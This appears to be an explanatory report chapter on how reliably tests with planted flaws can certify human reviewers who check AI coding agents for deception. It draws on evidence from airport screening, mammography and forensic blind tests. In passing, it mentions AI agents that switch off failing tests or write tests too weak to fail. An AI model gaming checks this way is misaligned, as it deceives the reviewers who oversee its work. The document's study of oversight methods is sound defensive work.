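A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a d′ of 1.68. With 20 planted and 20 clean items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.6, so the reviewer could be mediocre or excellent. With 100 of each, it runs from about 1.3 to 2.1.

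### What reliability measures

Psychologists usually treat a person's test score as a true score plus a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variance of the scores (their squared standard deviation) is the sum of the true variance and the error variance. Reliability is the true share:

reliability = true variance ÷ total variance

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and 20% comes from chance.

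It follows that the same test can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. Imagine two teams of reviewers who both catch 80% of planted flaws on average. In the first team, true hit rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of the reviewers are between 75% and 85%. In the second, the standard deviation is 10 points. If every reviewer receives a random selection of items, the binomial formula gives these test lengths:

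| Reliability wanted | Planted items needed, similar reviewers | Planted items needed, varied reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 147 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 252 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 567 | 135 |

A company therefore can't work out how many items it needs until it knows how much its reviewers differ. It can find out by trying a short test and using the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts what happens to a test's reliability, r, when the test becomes k times as long:

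new reliability = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

On a 20-item test, the varied team's scores would have a reliability of 0.57. Tripling the test to 60 items raises the reliability to (3 × 0.57) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.57), or 0.80, as in the table.

To find out how far one person's score could be from the truth, a company needs the standard error:

standard error = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − reliability)

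On the 60-item test, the varied team's scores would have a standard deviation of about 11.2 points, which gives a standard error of 5 points. So even though the test meets the usual standard, a reviewer who scores 80% could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from 70% to 90%.

The usual standards for reliability come from psychology textbooks. Buser and colleagues cite a minimum of 0.7 for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for a person, such as compulsory retraining or not getting a job, they cite at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. These thresholds are conventions. In practice, if scores follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen reviewers is truly better about 82% of the time at a reliability of 0.7, 85% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.9.

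### Why a good experiment can be a bad examination

An exercise that clearly shows the benefit of a course is often not good at telling a company's reviewers apart. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) drew attention to this problem in well-known psychological tasks.

In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed. They find blue ink harder to name when the word is "red" than when it is "blue". *Reliability and statistical power* explains that even small experiments show this effect, yet people who show a large effect the first time often don't when they are tested again. Both can be true because an effect is easiest to demonstrate when it is about the same size in everyone, which leaves little difference between people to measure.

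In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, tests redesigned to force people to process the conflicting information gave reliable individual scores with fewer than 100 trials per task. Vanderbilt University researchers built a test to measure how people differ in spotting AI-made faces, and concluded that the skill is a stable trait linked to a general ability to recognise objects (*New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery*, 2026). Code review depends much less on recognising objects, so a company would need to measure for itself how much its reviewers differ.

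### 1.2 million projected weapons

The best evidence on how many planted items a real workforce needs is Buser and colleagues' four-year study of how 728 European airport screeners responded to projected fake weapons.

To estimate reliability, the researchers sorted each screener's responses by date and grouped them into consecutive pairs. They randomly put one response from each pair in one pile and the other in a second, then compared the hit rates in the two piles across all screeners. If the screeners who did well in one pile also did well in the other, the scores were consistent. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times with different random splits and averaged the results.

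The table shows how many images each screener needed to see within six months and the percentage of screeners who saw that many.

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 images (84%) | 189 images (47%) | 125 images |
| 0.8 | 159 images (75%) | 324 images (18%) | 214 images |
| 0.9 | 357 images (48%) | 728 images (0%) | 481 images |

The larger numbers are extrapolations. Buser's team found that the Spearman–Brown formula fitted their data well, but checked it only for scores from up to 50 images. The figure of 728 also depends on a screener's ability staying the same while the images accumulate.

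By the same formula, these screeners' scores on a 20-image test would have had a reliability of only about 0.33 in the first half-year and 0.20 in the last.

Monthly scores aren't much better. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, requires managers to check projection scores every month and retrain anyone below a target, according to the Government Accountability Office's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016). At the European airport, screeners saw an average of 345 images per half-year, or about 58 a month. Based on the airport's figures, a score from 58 images would have had a reliability of about 0.6 in the first half-year and 0.4 in the last. If US screeners see a similar number, some must be getting retrained because of an unlucky month. Unnecessary retraining does little harm, but a score this unreliable would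 be a poor reason to take away someone's licence.

### When everyone scores well

The airport's screeners needed twice as many images by the end because their scores had risen. Their average hit rate was below 90% in the first five half-years and higher after that, which left little room at the top of the scale. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect.

If three screeners catch 70%, 80% and 90% of the images, 100 images are usually enough to rank them. If they catch 94%, 96% and 98%, the best and worst differ by only about four misses in 100, and chance can easily hide that difference. Random error also shrinks when scores are high, as it did at this airport, but the true differences between screeners shrank more, so reliability fell.

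The rise in detection may have come from experience, training and better recruitment, but screeners may also have come to recognize the images. A screener who saw the average number of images in all four years would have seen about 2,760. The two image libraries held about 500 objects, and a tenth of them were replaced each year, so each object would have come up four or five times on average. Buser and colleagues didn't have the data to separate skill from familiarity with the images.

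A company could separate skill from memory by keeping some planted items in reserve. If reviewers catch 95% of the old items but only 80% of the new ones, much of their improvement is probably memory. Companies that pay online workers to label data have the same problem with "gold" questions, which have known answers and are mixed in to check the workers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that when the pool is small, the questions repeat and workers flag them.

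An earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger shows how much a ceiling effect can reduce reliability. It correlated screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. For 333 cabin-baggage screeners with a standard set of images, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months. Because each hit rate used only half the images, the Spearman–Brown formula would raise this to about 0.50, which is still too low to judge individual screeners. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, who had harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

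Difficulty probably wasn't the only reason. The cabin screeners had worked with the same images for several weeks before the study began, whereas the checked-baggage screeners had practised on different ones. The checked-baggage system also used fixed pictures of whole bags, while the cabin system projected items into random bags. A knife may be obvious in one bag and almost invisible in another, which adds luck to the score.

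As a remedy, Buser's team recommends replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. TSA officials told GAO that they do something similar and also re-examine images that screeners often miss, in case those are unrealistically hard.

### Do the scores predict who finds real weapons?

Even a perfectly consistent score could measure only how well someone spots fakes. To check this, Buser and colleagues compared the projection scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. They used just under 1,200 tests of about 470 screeners.

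Screeners who did better on projected weapons also did better in the covert tests. A projection score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding the real item, after adjusting for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the type of X-ray machine. Screeners found 79% of the real items on average, so a screener whose projection score was one standard deviation above average would find about 85%, and one whose score was one standard deviation below average would find about 72%.

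This difference is useful, but the study couldn't measure false alarms, so it doesn't prove that the better scorers were more skilled. They may just have sent more bags for a hand search. That habit could also make someone's hit rate very consistent, so high reliability doesn't rule it out.

The comparison was also not strictly a prediction, because each screener's projection score included images from up to six months after the covert test. The airport discussed every test result with the screeners involved, so a screener who had missed a real bomb may have been more careful afterward.

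Hit rates were higher on projected weapons than on real ones, perhaps partly because some projected images look unrealistic. But the airport chose what to hide and how well to hide it, so the 79% doesn't predict the hit rate in real attacks.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018), in *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, tested TSA screeners with 72 simulated X-ray pictures on a tablet. Those who did well were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. In their 2017 poster on the research, they disclose that two of them own a company that assesses aviation-security performance. The three researchers also compared projection scores with covert tests and, according to Buser's team, found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

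The missing correlation isn't strong evidence against projection scores, because covert tests are too rare to say much about any one person. In Buser's study, each screener had an average of only 2.5. If a covert test reveals as much about a screener as one projected image did in the first half-year, a score from 2.5 tests has a reliability of about 0.06. Unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything, since the highest correlation to expect between two scores is

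√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Even with perfectly reliable projection scores, the limit here would be about 0.24. An airport can use covert tests to check whether its projection scores are informative across hundreds of screeners, but not whether one screener's score is right.

### When the covert tests are unreliable too

Using covert tests as the standard also assumes that the people being tested can't tell. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to repeat local staff's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so officials concluded that the local results had overstated their performance. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

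The problem hadn't gone away three years later. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019) compared tests by local teams with tests by headquarters teams that used the same scenarios. At passenger checkpoints, local teams recorded higher detection rates in all three six-month periods, and the gap was larger than the TSA's own limit. For checked baggage, the two teams' results agreed well enough. The rates are classified.

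The auditors saw some likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also built their own test items, partly from materials they bought themselves, so some items were probably easier to find than others.

The TSA's inspection office takes more precautions. It tells an airport's security director only just before the tests begin, tests several checkpoints at once and then leaves, because word spreads quickly. It also discards results from screeners who have met the same item before. A company that wants to check its reviewers' exam scores against surprise tests at work could copy all of this, for example by having someone outside the team plant the flaws, use each one only once, and send them to several reviewers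 on the same morning.

### How long would it take for code reviewers?

Airport screeners get through 100 planted images quickly because each picture takes seconds. Code takes far longer to review, and OpenAI's contractors typically spent 50 minutes on each answer. At that rate, one reviewer would need more than four working weeks to finish a test with 100 planted and 100 clean items.

Planting flaws in ordinary work spreads out the effort but takes even longer. If a reviewer checks ten changes a day and 2% contain planted flaws, the reviewer sees about one planted flaw a week. Reaching 100 takes about two years, and by then both the reviewer and the AI agents will have changed.

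A rule of thumb from research on online workers gives a smaller number. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, the number of control questions should equal the square root of the number of items a worker labels. A reviewer who checks 2,500 changes a year would get 50 planted flaws. But the rule comes from work on tasks such as estimating a product's price, not on decisions about people's careers. On the airport's figures, 50 items would give a reliability of only about 0.4 to 0.6.

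Shorter items would help, such as single functions instead of whole changes, but they would leave out flaws that span several files. Spreading a test over several days may also be better than holding it all at once. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that some abilities may need more than one session to measure, since people's performance varies from day to day.

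A company can measure its team's performance much sooner than any one member's. If ten reviewers each judge 20 randomly chosen planted flaws, their 200 verdicts are enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about six percentage points. The company could use that estimate to judge whether the team needs more time, better tools or a course, without having to identify the weakest reviewer.

A program that has to judge individual reviewers can save time by starting everyone with 20 planted items and giving more only to those with borderline scores. A reviewer who truly catches 80% of flaws would catch ten or fewer out of 20 only about 0.3% of the time, so a score that low is strong evidence that the reviewer's true rate is below 80%. A score of 15 or 16 is weak evidence either way, so reviewers in that range should get another 80 items.

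## What can a certificate based on simulations prove?

A certificate based on simulated deception can prove that a reviewer caught a certain share of planted flaws on one day, under test conditions. It can't yet prove that the reviewer would catch an AI agent's own deceptions at work, because nobody has published a comparison of how reviewers do on each. Medicine and forensic science have long faced the same gap between performance on a test and on the job, and their methods could close part of it.

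### Four steps from a score to a decision

Suppose the newsletter company tests its engineers on 100 planted flaws and 100 clean changes. Those who do well get a certificate with the words "This person can catch deceptive AI outputs", and may then approve code alone.

That conclusion is an argument that starts with a score and ends with a decision, as the testing researcher Michael Kane explained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Kane wanted researchers to look for evidence where the argument was most doubtful, but too often they collected whatever was easiest to get.

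Kane's later work divides the argument into four steps. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain them for tests that use medical simulators. For the company's certificate, they look like this:

| Step | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The score correctly records what the engineer did | A "clean" change contains a real bug, and the engineer loses a mark for finding it |
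| Generalisation | The engineer would score about the same on other items of the same kind | The test is too short, or half the flaws are disabled tests |
| Extrapolation | The engineer does about as well in real work | Real deceptions look different, or the engineer checks less carefully on an ordinary day |
| Decision | Acting on the score does more good than harm | The company drops other checks because its reviewers have certificates |

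The company can test the first two steps itself by having a second engineer confirm the labels and by using enough items. The last two need evidence from outside the test. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, find the same pattern in professional examinations and note that the argument is only as strong as its weakest step. Adding another 1,000 planted flaws would make the engineers' scores more consistent, but no more representative of how they perform on the job.

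An easier way to strengthen the argument is to claim less. The company could write that an engineer "rejected 84 of 100 planted flaws and 9 of 100 sound changes in an announced test on 4 March". The truth of that statement depends on little more than correct scoring. But a manager who reads it and lets the engineer approve code alone is assuming the argument's other steps without checking them.

### Nobody knows what the reviewer missed

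The best evidence for an examination would be that people who pass it do the job well and people who fail do it badly. Margolis and colleagues note that no one can collect this evidence for a compulsory licence, because people who fail never practise. Researchers can collect it for voluntary certificates. In one study that Margolis and colleagues cite, heart attack patients had 19% lower mortality when their doctor held a specialist certificate. But better doctors may be more likely to seek certificates, so the examination may not explain the difference. Lipner also works for the American Board of Internal Medicine, which issues such certificates.

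The newsletter company could avoid the licensing problem at first by ignoring the scores. For six months, reviewers who passed and reviewers who failed would all keep reviewing, with a second reviewer checking their work. The company could then compare the two groups.

The company would still need to know what each group of reviewers had missed. When a reviewer approves a deceptive change, the record shows an ordinary approval. The company could recheck a random sample of approved changes more thoroughly. If 2% of changes are deceptive, and reviewers catch 80% of those but also wrongly flag 20% of honest changes, about five in every 1,000 approved changes contain a missed deception. The company would have to recheck about 2,000 approved changes to find ten misses across the whole team, and the recheck would have to catch deceptions the reviewers had missed.

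The usual reply is to run covert tests, like those the European airport compared with its projection scores. These tests can show whether people are less careful when they don't know they're being tested, but they can't show whether an AI agent's own deceptions are harder to spot, because somebody invented the hidden flaws.

According to Margolis and colleagues, Kane made a related objection to studies that correlate one measure with another, arguing that the second measure then needs a new argument. For code reviewers, the best second measure is probably a set of real incidents, because nobody designed them. These would have come to light in some other way, such as through a customer complaint, and there may be only a handful.

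### When radiologists took the test

Radiologists who read mammograms (breast X-rays) offer the most direct comparison of test scores with real work. They look for something rare, and a cancer they miss is often found later, when a second reader spots it or the patient falls ill. Health services also give them test sets of old mammograms with known outcomes.

Some radiologists do better at work than in a test. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already judged in the clinic, mixed with mammograms they hadn't seen. The sets contained more cancers than usual. On average, the radiologists had done significantly better in the clinic and had differed less from one another there.

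For a certificate, the smaller differences between radiologists at work matter more than a uniform shift in scores would. If every radiologist had scored five points too low in the laboratory, the health service could lower the pass mark by five points. But if laboratory scores exaggerate the differences between radiologists, someone could fail because of a gap that hardly exists at work.

Another study found that readers did, if anything, better in the test than at work. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten expert readers 200 cases each from their own past work. They suggest that earlier studies got lower test results because the radiologists had extra images or computer assistance in the clinic but not in the laboratory. The choice of cases may also have raised the test scores in this study. Each set was designed to include ten cancers that the reader had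 caught at work and ten that the reader had missed, so readers had plenty of room to improve on their first reading.

Soh and colleagues also used Kendall's W to measure how closely each reader's test decisions matched the original ones. Perfect agreement scores 1, but with only two readings, unrelated decisions score about 0.5 rather than 0.

| Comparison | W |
|---|---|
| Same test taken twice by another group | 0.77 |
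| Original decision and test in the clinic | 0.72 |
| Original decision and test in a laboratory | 0.73 |
| Original decision and test in a laboratory, without the patient's earlier mammograms | 0.69 |

People disagree with their own earlier judgments fairly often, and the test increased that disagreement only slightly. The room where they read made no real difference. Agreement was lowest when readers lacked the earlier mammograms, although different readers took that version. The equivalent for code reviewers would be a test that hides the program's earlier versions. Soh and colleagues warn that the test represented some readers' work better than others'.

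These results concern repeated decisions about the same cases. A certificate also requires that people who score badly in the test do worse at work. Chen, James and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship Between Mammography Readers Real-life Performance and Performance in a Test set*, checked this in the UK breast screening programme. Readers with unusually low test scores found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, while the others found 7.9. About 14% of the women whom the low scorers called back had cancer, against 17% for the rest. (The paper's abstract gives these as 0.14% and 0.17%, which appear to be proportions with a percent sign added by mistake.)

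The low scorers therefore found about 9% fewer cancers on average. That is a good reason to offer them training, but a weak reason to stop any one of them from working, because some may still do well in the clinic.

Code reviewers' test scores may well predict their performance at work less accurately than mammography readers' scores do. A mammography test uses real cancers, so it differs from the job only in the conditions under which people work. A code review test with planted flaws also differs from the job because its deceptions are invented.

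### Tests that nobody announces

Forensic laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests, and analysts usually know when they are taking one. In a 1977 US study, laboratories received some announced samples and some disguised as ordinary casework. They wrongly reported matches and missed real ones more often with the disguised samples, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019).

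The Houston Forensic Science Center began running tests disguised as real cases in 2015. Its quality staff invent a suspect, obtain a genuine police case number and hand in the test evidence at the police property room. Several police officers let the staff submit requests in their names. If an analyst phones one of these officers with a question, the officer knows to answer as if the case were real.

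By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these tests and reported spotting 51. Excluding 40 second opinions that they knew about, they spotted about 6% of the tests overall and 11% of those with drug samples.

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, a fired bullet looked too clean, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it. In a software company, the equivalent might be a change that nobody requested, or one from an account that had never submitted code.

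The laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks card for identifying a test and charges them $1 for a wrong guess. This helps staff disguise the tests better, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it also made analysts more alert to them. Analysts could also recognise a test without reporting it, so they may have recognised more than 51.

By 2018 the laboratory aimed for disguised tests to equal 5% of its monthly casework. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

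All 901 results were satisfactory, which is reassuring about the laboratory but doesn't show which analysts are better. Satisfactory results can also include many inconclusive ones. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that the laboratory's examiners never wrongly matched a bullet or cartridge case to another, and never wrongly ruled out a match. But they called the evidence inconclusive in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer (43%). The paper gives the figure as 40.3%, apparently because it also counts 29 items that weren't fit for comparison. When the items came from different guns, examiners called 74% of comparisons inconclusive.

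The laboratory accepted these answers because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. A code-review test needs its own rule for "I'm not sure, ask someone else". A reviewer could pass by refusing to decide if that answer never loses a mark, but reviewers will learn to guess if it always does. The company could count such answers separately and limit how many a reviewer may give.

Blind tests can also correct the results of an announced examination. If ten certified reviewers catch 85% of the flaws in the examination but only 65% of similar flaws hidden in their work, the examination overstates the team's everyday performance by about 20 percentage points.

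### Leaked items and new AI models

Once an examination affects people's careers, some of them will try to find out what is in it, and courses will appear to prepare them. Margolis and colleagues see no harm in such a course if it teaches the skill that the test measures. For example, a course could teach engineers to compare every claim in a summary with the code. But if it teaches them that the examiners often hide flaws in database requests, scores will rise without anyone becoming a better reviewer.

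One remedy is to write new items. Some US medical boards now test doctors online throughout the year and show them the answers immediately, so they have to write and try out new questions every year. Software can produce variants of a question in seconds, but Margolis and colleagues are cautious about this because few if any studies have shown that seeing one variant doesn't help with the next. An AI model could turn the newsletter item into one about text messages, but an engineer who had heard about the original would still know where to look.

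Keeping the items secret doesn't help if the AI agent changes. An engineer may have earned a certificate after being tested on flaws modelled on those of an agent that switches off failing tests. If the company moves to an agent that writes tests too weak to fail, the old score is much less informative.

A reviewer's certificate should therefore expire on a fixed date, and the company should also check whether it still holds whenever the agent changes. A short test of the whole team would be enough for this check, with flaws modelled on the new agent's behaviour. The company would retest individuals only if the team's hit rate had fallen sharply. Some medical boards already test doctors in small instalments, sending them between one and 30 questions every month or two.

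Making certificates expire doesn't fully solve the problem, because the new test can include only deceptions that somebody has already noticed. During the first months with a new agent, the company knows least about how the agent misleads people, so its reviewers' certificates are least reliable then.

### One reviewer or the whole team?

An engineer at work may have an AI monitor, automatic tests and a colleague nearby. An examination that takes these away tests engineers under conditions they don't work in. Professional examinations have moved towards allowing such help. The American Board of Internal Medicine lets candidates use a reference tool that doctors consult at work, and the US accountancy examination supplies the official rules. Margolis and colleagues recommend time limits, because without them a layperson might pass by looking everything up.

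AI tools create a further problem because they can give a verdict as well as information. If the monitor catches 85 of the 100 planted flaws and the pass mark is 80, a candidate who always agrees with the monitor will pass. The test therefore needs plenty of items on which the monitor is wrong, and the company should score these separately.

A certificate could also cover the team or the whole process. Consider two reviewers who each catch 80% of flaws and wrongly flag 20% of sound changes, and either of whom can block a change. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 96% of flaws but block 36% of sound changes. If they always miss the same flaws, the pair still catches only 80%. Testing them together can show which case is closer to the truth, which their individual scores can't. In breast screening, a second reader raises the number of cancers found by 6% to 15%, according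 to RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms*.

Because two examiners have to agree on every conclusion, the Houston firearms results are already evidence about the laboratory's procedure, which is what protects a defendant.

But a team certificate is harder to keep up to date, because it becomes less informative whenever someone leaves or the company changes its monitor. A team can also pass because one careful member makes up for three careless ones, and an engineer can't take the certificate to another employer. The company still needs an individual score to decide whether one engineer can approve code alone, but a test of the whole process is more informative for deciding whether to release the product.

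### How to set a pass mark

Most licensing and certification programmes use some version of the Angoff method to set pass marks. Each expert on a panel imagines candidates who are only just good enough for the job, estimates what share of them would get each item right, and adds up the estimates. The pass mark is the average of the experts' totals. Carney, Parikh and colleagues (2013) used an Angoff approach in *Diagnostic mammography* to set minimum standards for doctors who read mammograms.

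Here is how three experts might judge four planted flaws:

| Flaw | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failing test switched off | 90% | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Account lock removed | 80% | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Opt-out condition missing | 70% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Exaggerated claim about speed | 40% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The averages add up to 2.9 out of 4. In a test of 100 flaws with the same mix, the pass mark would be 72.5, or 73 in practice.

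Suppose everyone finds the disabled tests and the company replaces them with subtler ones, which the panel thinks 50% of barely adequate reviewers would catch. The total falls to 2.5, and the pass mark for 100 flaws falls to 62.5. If the company kept the old mark, it would fail people who would have passed the year before, even though nobody had decided to raise the standard. If leaked items made the test easier, keeping the old mark would pass people who would have failed the year before.

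The estimates are hard to make. Margolis and colleagues report that experts who qualified long ago may expect too much of a beginner. Panels for AI review have a worse problem because nobody has established how much deception an adequate reviewer catches. Trial results can help. If six out of ten engineers caught the missing opt-out condition, an expert who guessed 95% should probably reconsider.

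The company can also ask the panel for the lowest and highest failure rates it would accept, and compare these with the actual results. This check, called the Hofstee method, can expose an absurd pass mark, but one that looks sensible may still be unsafe. A reviewer who scores 73 misses more than a quarter of the flaws, and whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the flaws could cause and who else is checking.

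### Why false alarms need their own limit

A pass mark based only on planted flaws would certify someone who rejects every change. Combining hits and false alarms in one score doesn't fully solve this. On the company's test, a reviewer who catches all 100 flaws but rejects 40 of the 100 clean changes gets 80% of the verdicts right, as does one who catches 80 flaws and rejects 20 clean changes. At work, where perhaps 2% of changes are deceptive, the first would wrongly reject 392 of every 1,000 changes and the second 196.

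A limit on false alarms alone would be no better. A study of 123 radiologists found that the share of cancers they caught ranged from 27% to 100%, and varied widely even among those with similar false-alarm rates (summarised in OBG Management, 2008). A certificate should therefore require both a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate.

The company can choose the second limit by working out how many wrongful rejections it can handle. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviewer would wrongly reject 98 of the 1,000 changes. If each one takes an hour to sort out, that is about two and a half weeks of someone's time.

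False alarms are also easier to measure at work than misses, because when a change is rejected, its author complains or another engineer looks at it again. A participant at a US National Academies workshop suggested using test sets to measure how many cancers mammogram readers catch, and records of real work to measure their false alarms. The company could do the same and devote more of its examination to planted flaws, although somebody would have to check that the rejected changes were sound.

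### Training, ranking and licensing

The same score can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of a test that medical students take at the end of a placement in children's medicine. Evidence that the test works for that purpose wouldn't justify using it to decide which trainee doctors may practise independently.

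| Use of the scores | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to teach | A few wasted hours | Correct labels and enough verdicts to show what the team misses |
| Ranking reviewers | The wrong person gets the hardest work or a promotion | Also, equally difficult items for everyone, a reliability of at least 0.8, and signs that high scorers do better at work |
| Licensing reviewers | Someone loses their job, or harmful code gets through | Also, a reliability of about 0.9, a justified pass mark, recent items, blind tests, and evidence that the licence reduces harm |

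Even for training, the company should be careful with individual results, because a test may contain only a few flaws of each kind. The whole team's results are a better guide to what the next course should cover.

Scores can be used to rank reviewers as long as the better scorers are also the better reviewers, even if the scores don't predict how much deception each person will catch. The British mammography results are roughly this kind of evidence. Nobody has published anything similar for people who review AI outputs.

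Licensing also requires evidence about the consequences of using the test. Cook and Hatala illustrate this with a blood test for prostate cancer. Its results are consistent and strongly linked to the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and to treatment that often doesn't help. A reviewer test could also be accurate but do harm, for example by disqualifying so many reviewers that the rest had to rush.

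New tests are often ready for use in training but not in licensing. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies Kane's four steps to a checklist for preparing a surgical robot and concludes that this is true of the checklist. That assessment used a real robot, whereas a simulation-based test for reviewers uses planted flaws.

### Is a weak certificate better than none?

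A certificate can make a company less safe even if it makes the reviewers better. Suppose reviewers catch 60 of every 100 deceptive changes, and a second check catches half of the other 40, so 20 get through. After the company introduces a certificate, its certified reviewers catch 70. If a manager then drops the second check because the reviewers are certified, 30 get through.

Having no test carries a similar risk. The company still has to decide who may approve code, and without scores it will probably rely on seniority or confidence. Confidence was a poor guide in the coding-agent experiment described earlier. Customers may also be reassured to hear that a human approved every change, even if no one has tested that person.

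The test is therefore worth having, provided that the company doesn't remove other checks because of it. Low scores deserve more weight than high ones. An engineer who misses most of the planted flaws in a quiet room, with plenty of time and a warning to expect them, is unlikely to do much better on a busy afternoon. But the radiologists' better performance in the clinic is a reason to retest an engineer before acting on a low score, preferably in conditions closer to the job. A high score doesn't show whether the engineer would notice a deception that no designer had thought of.
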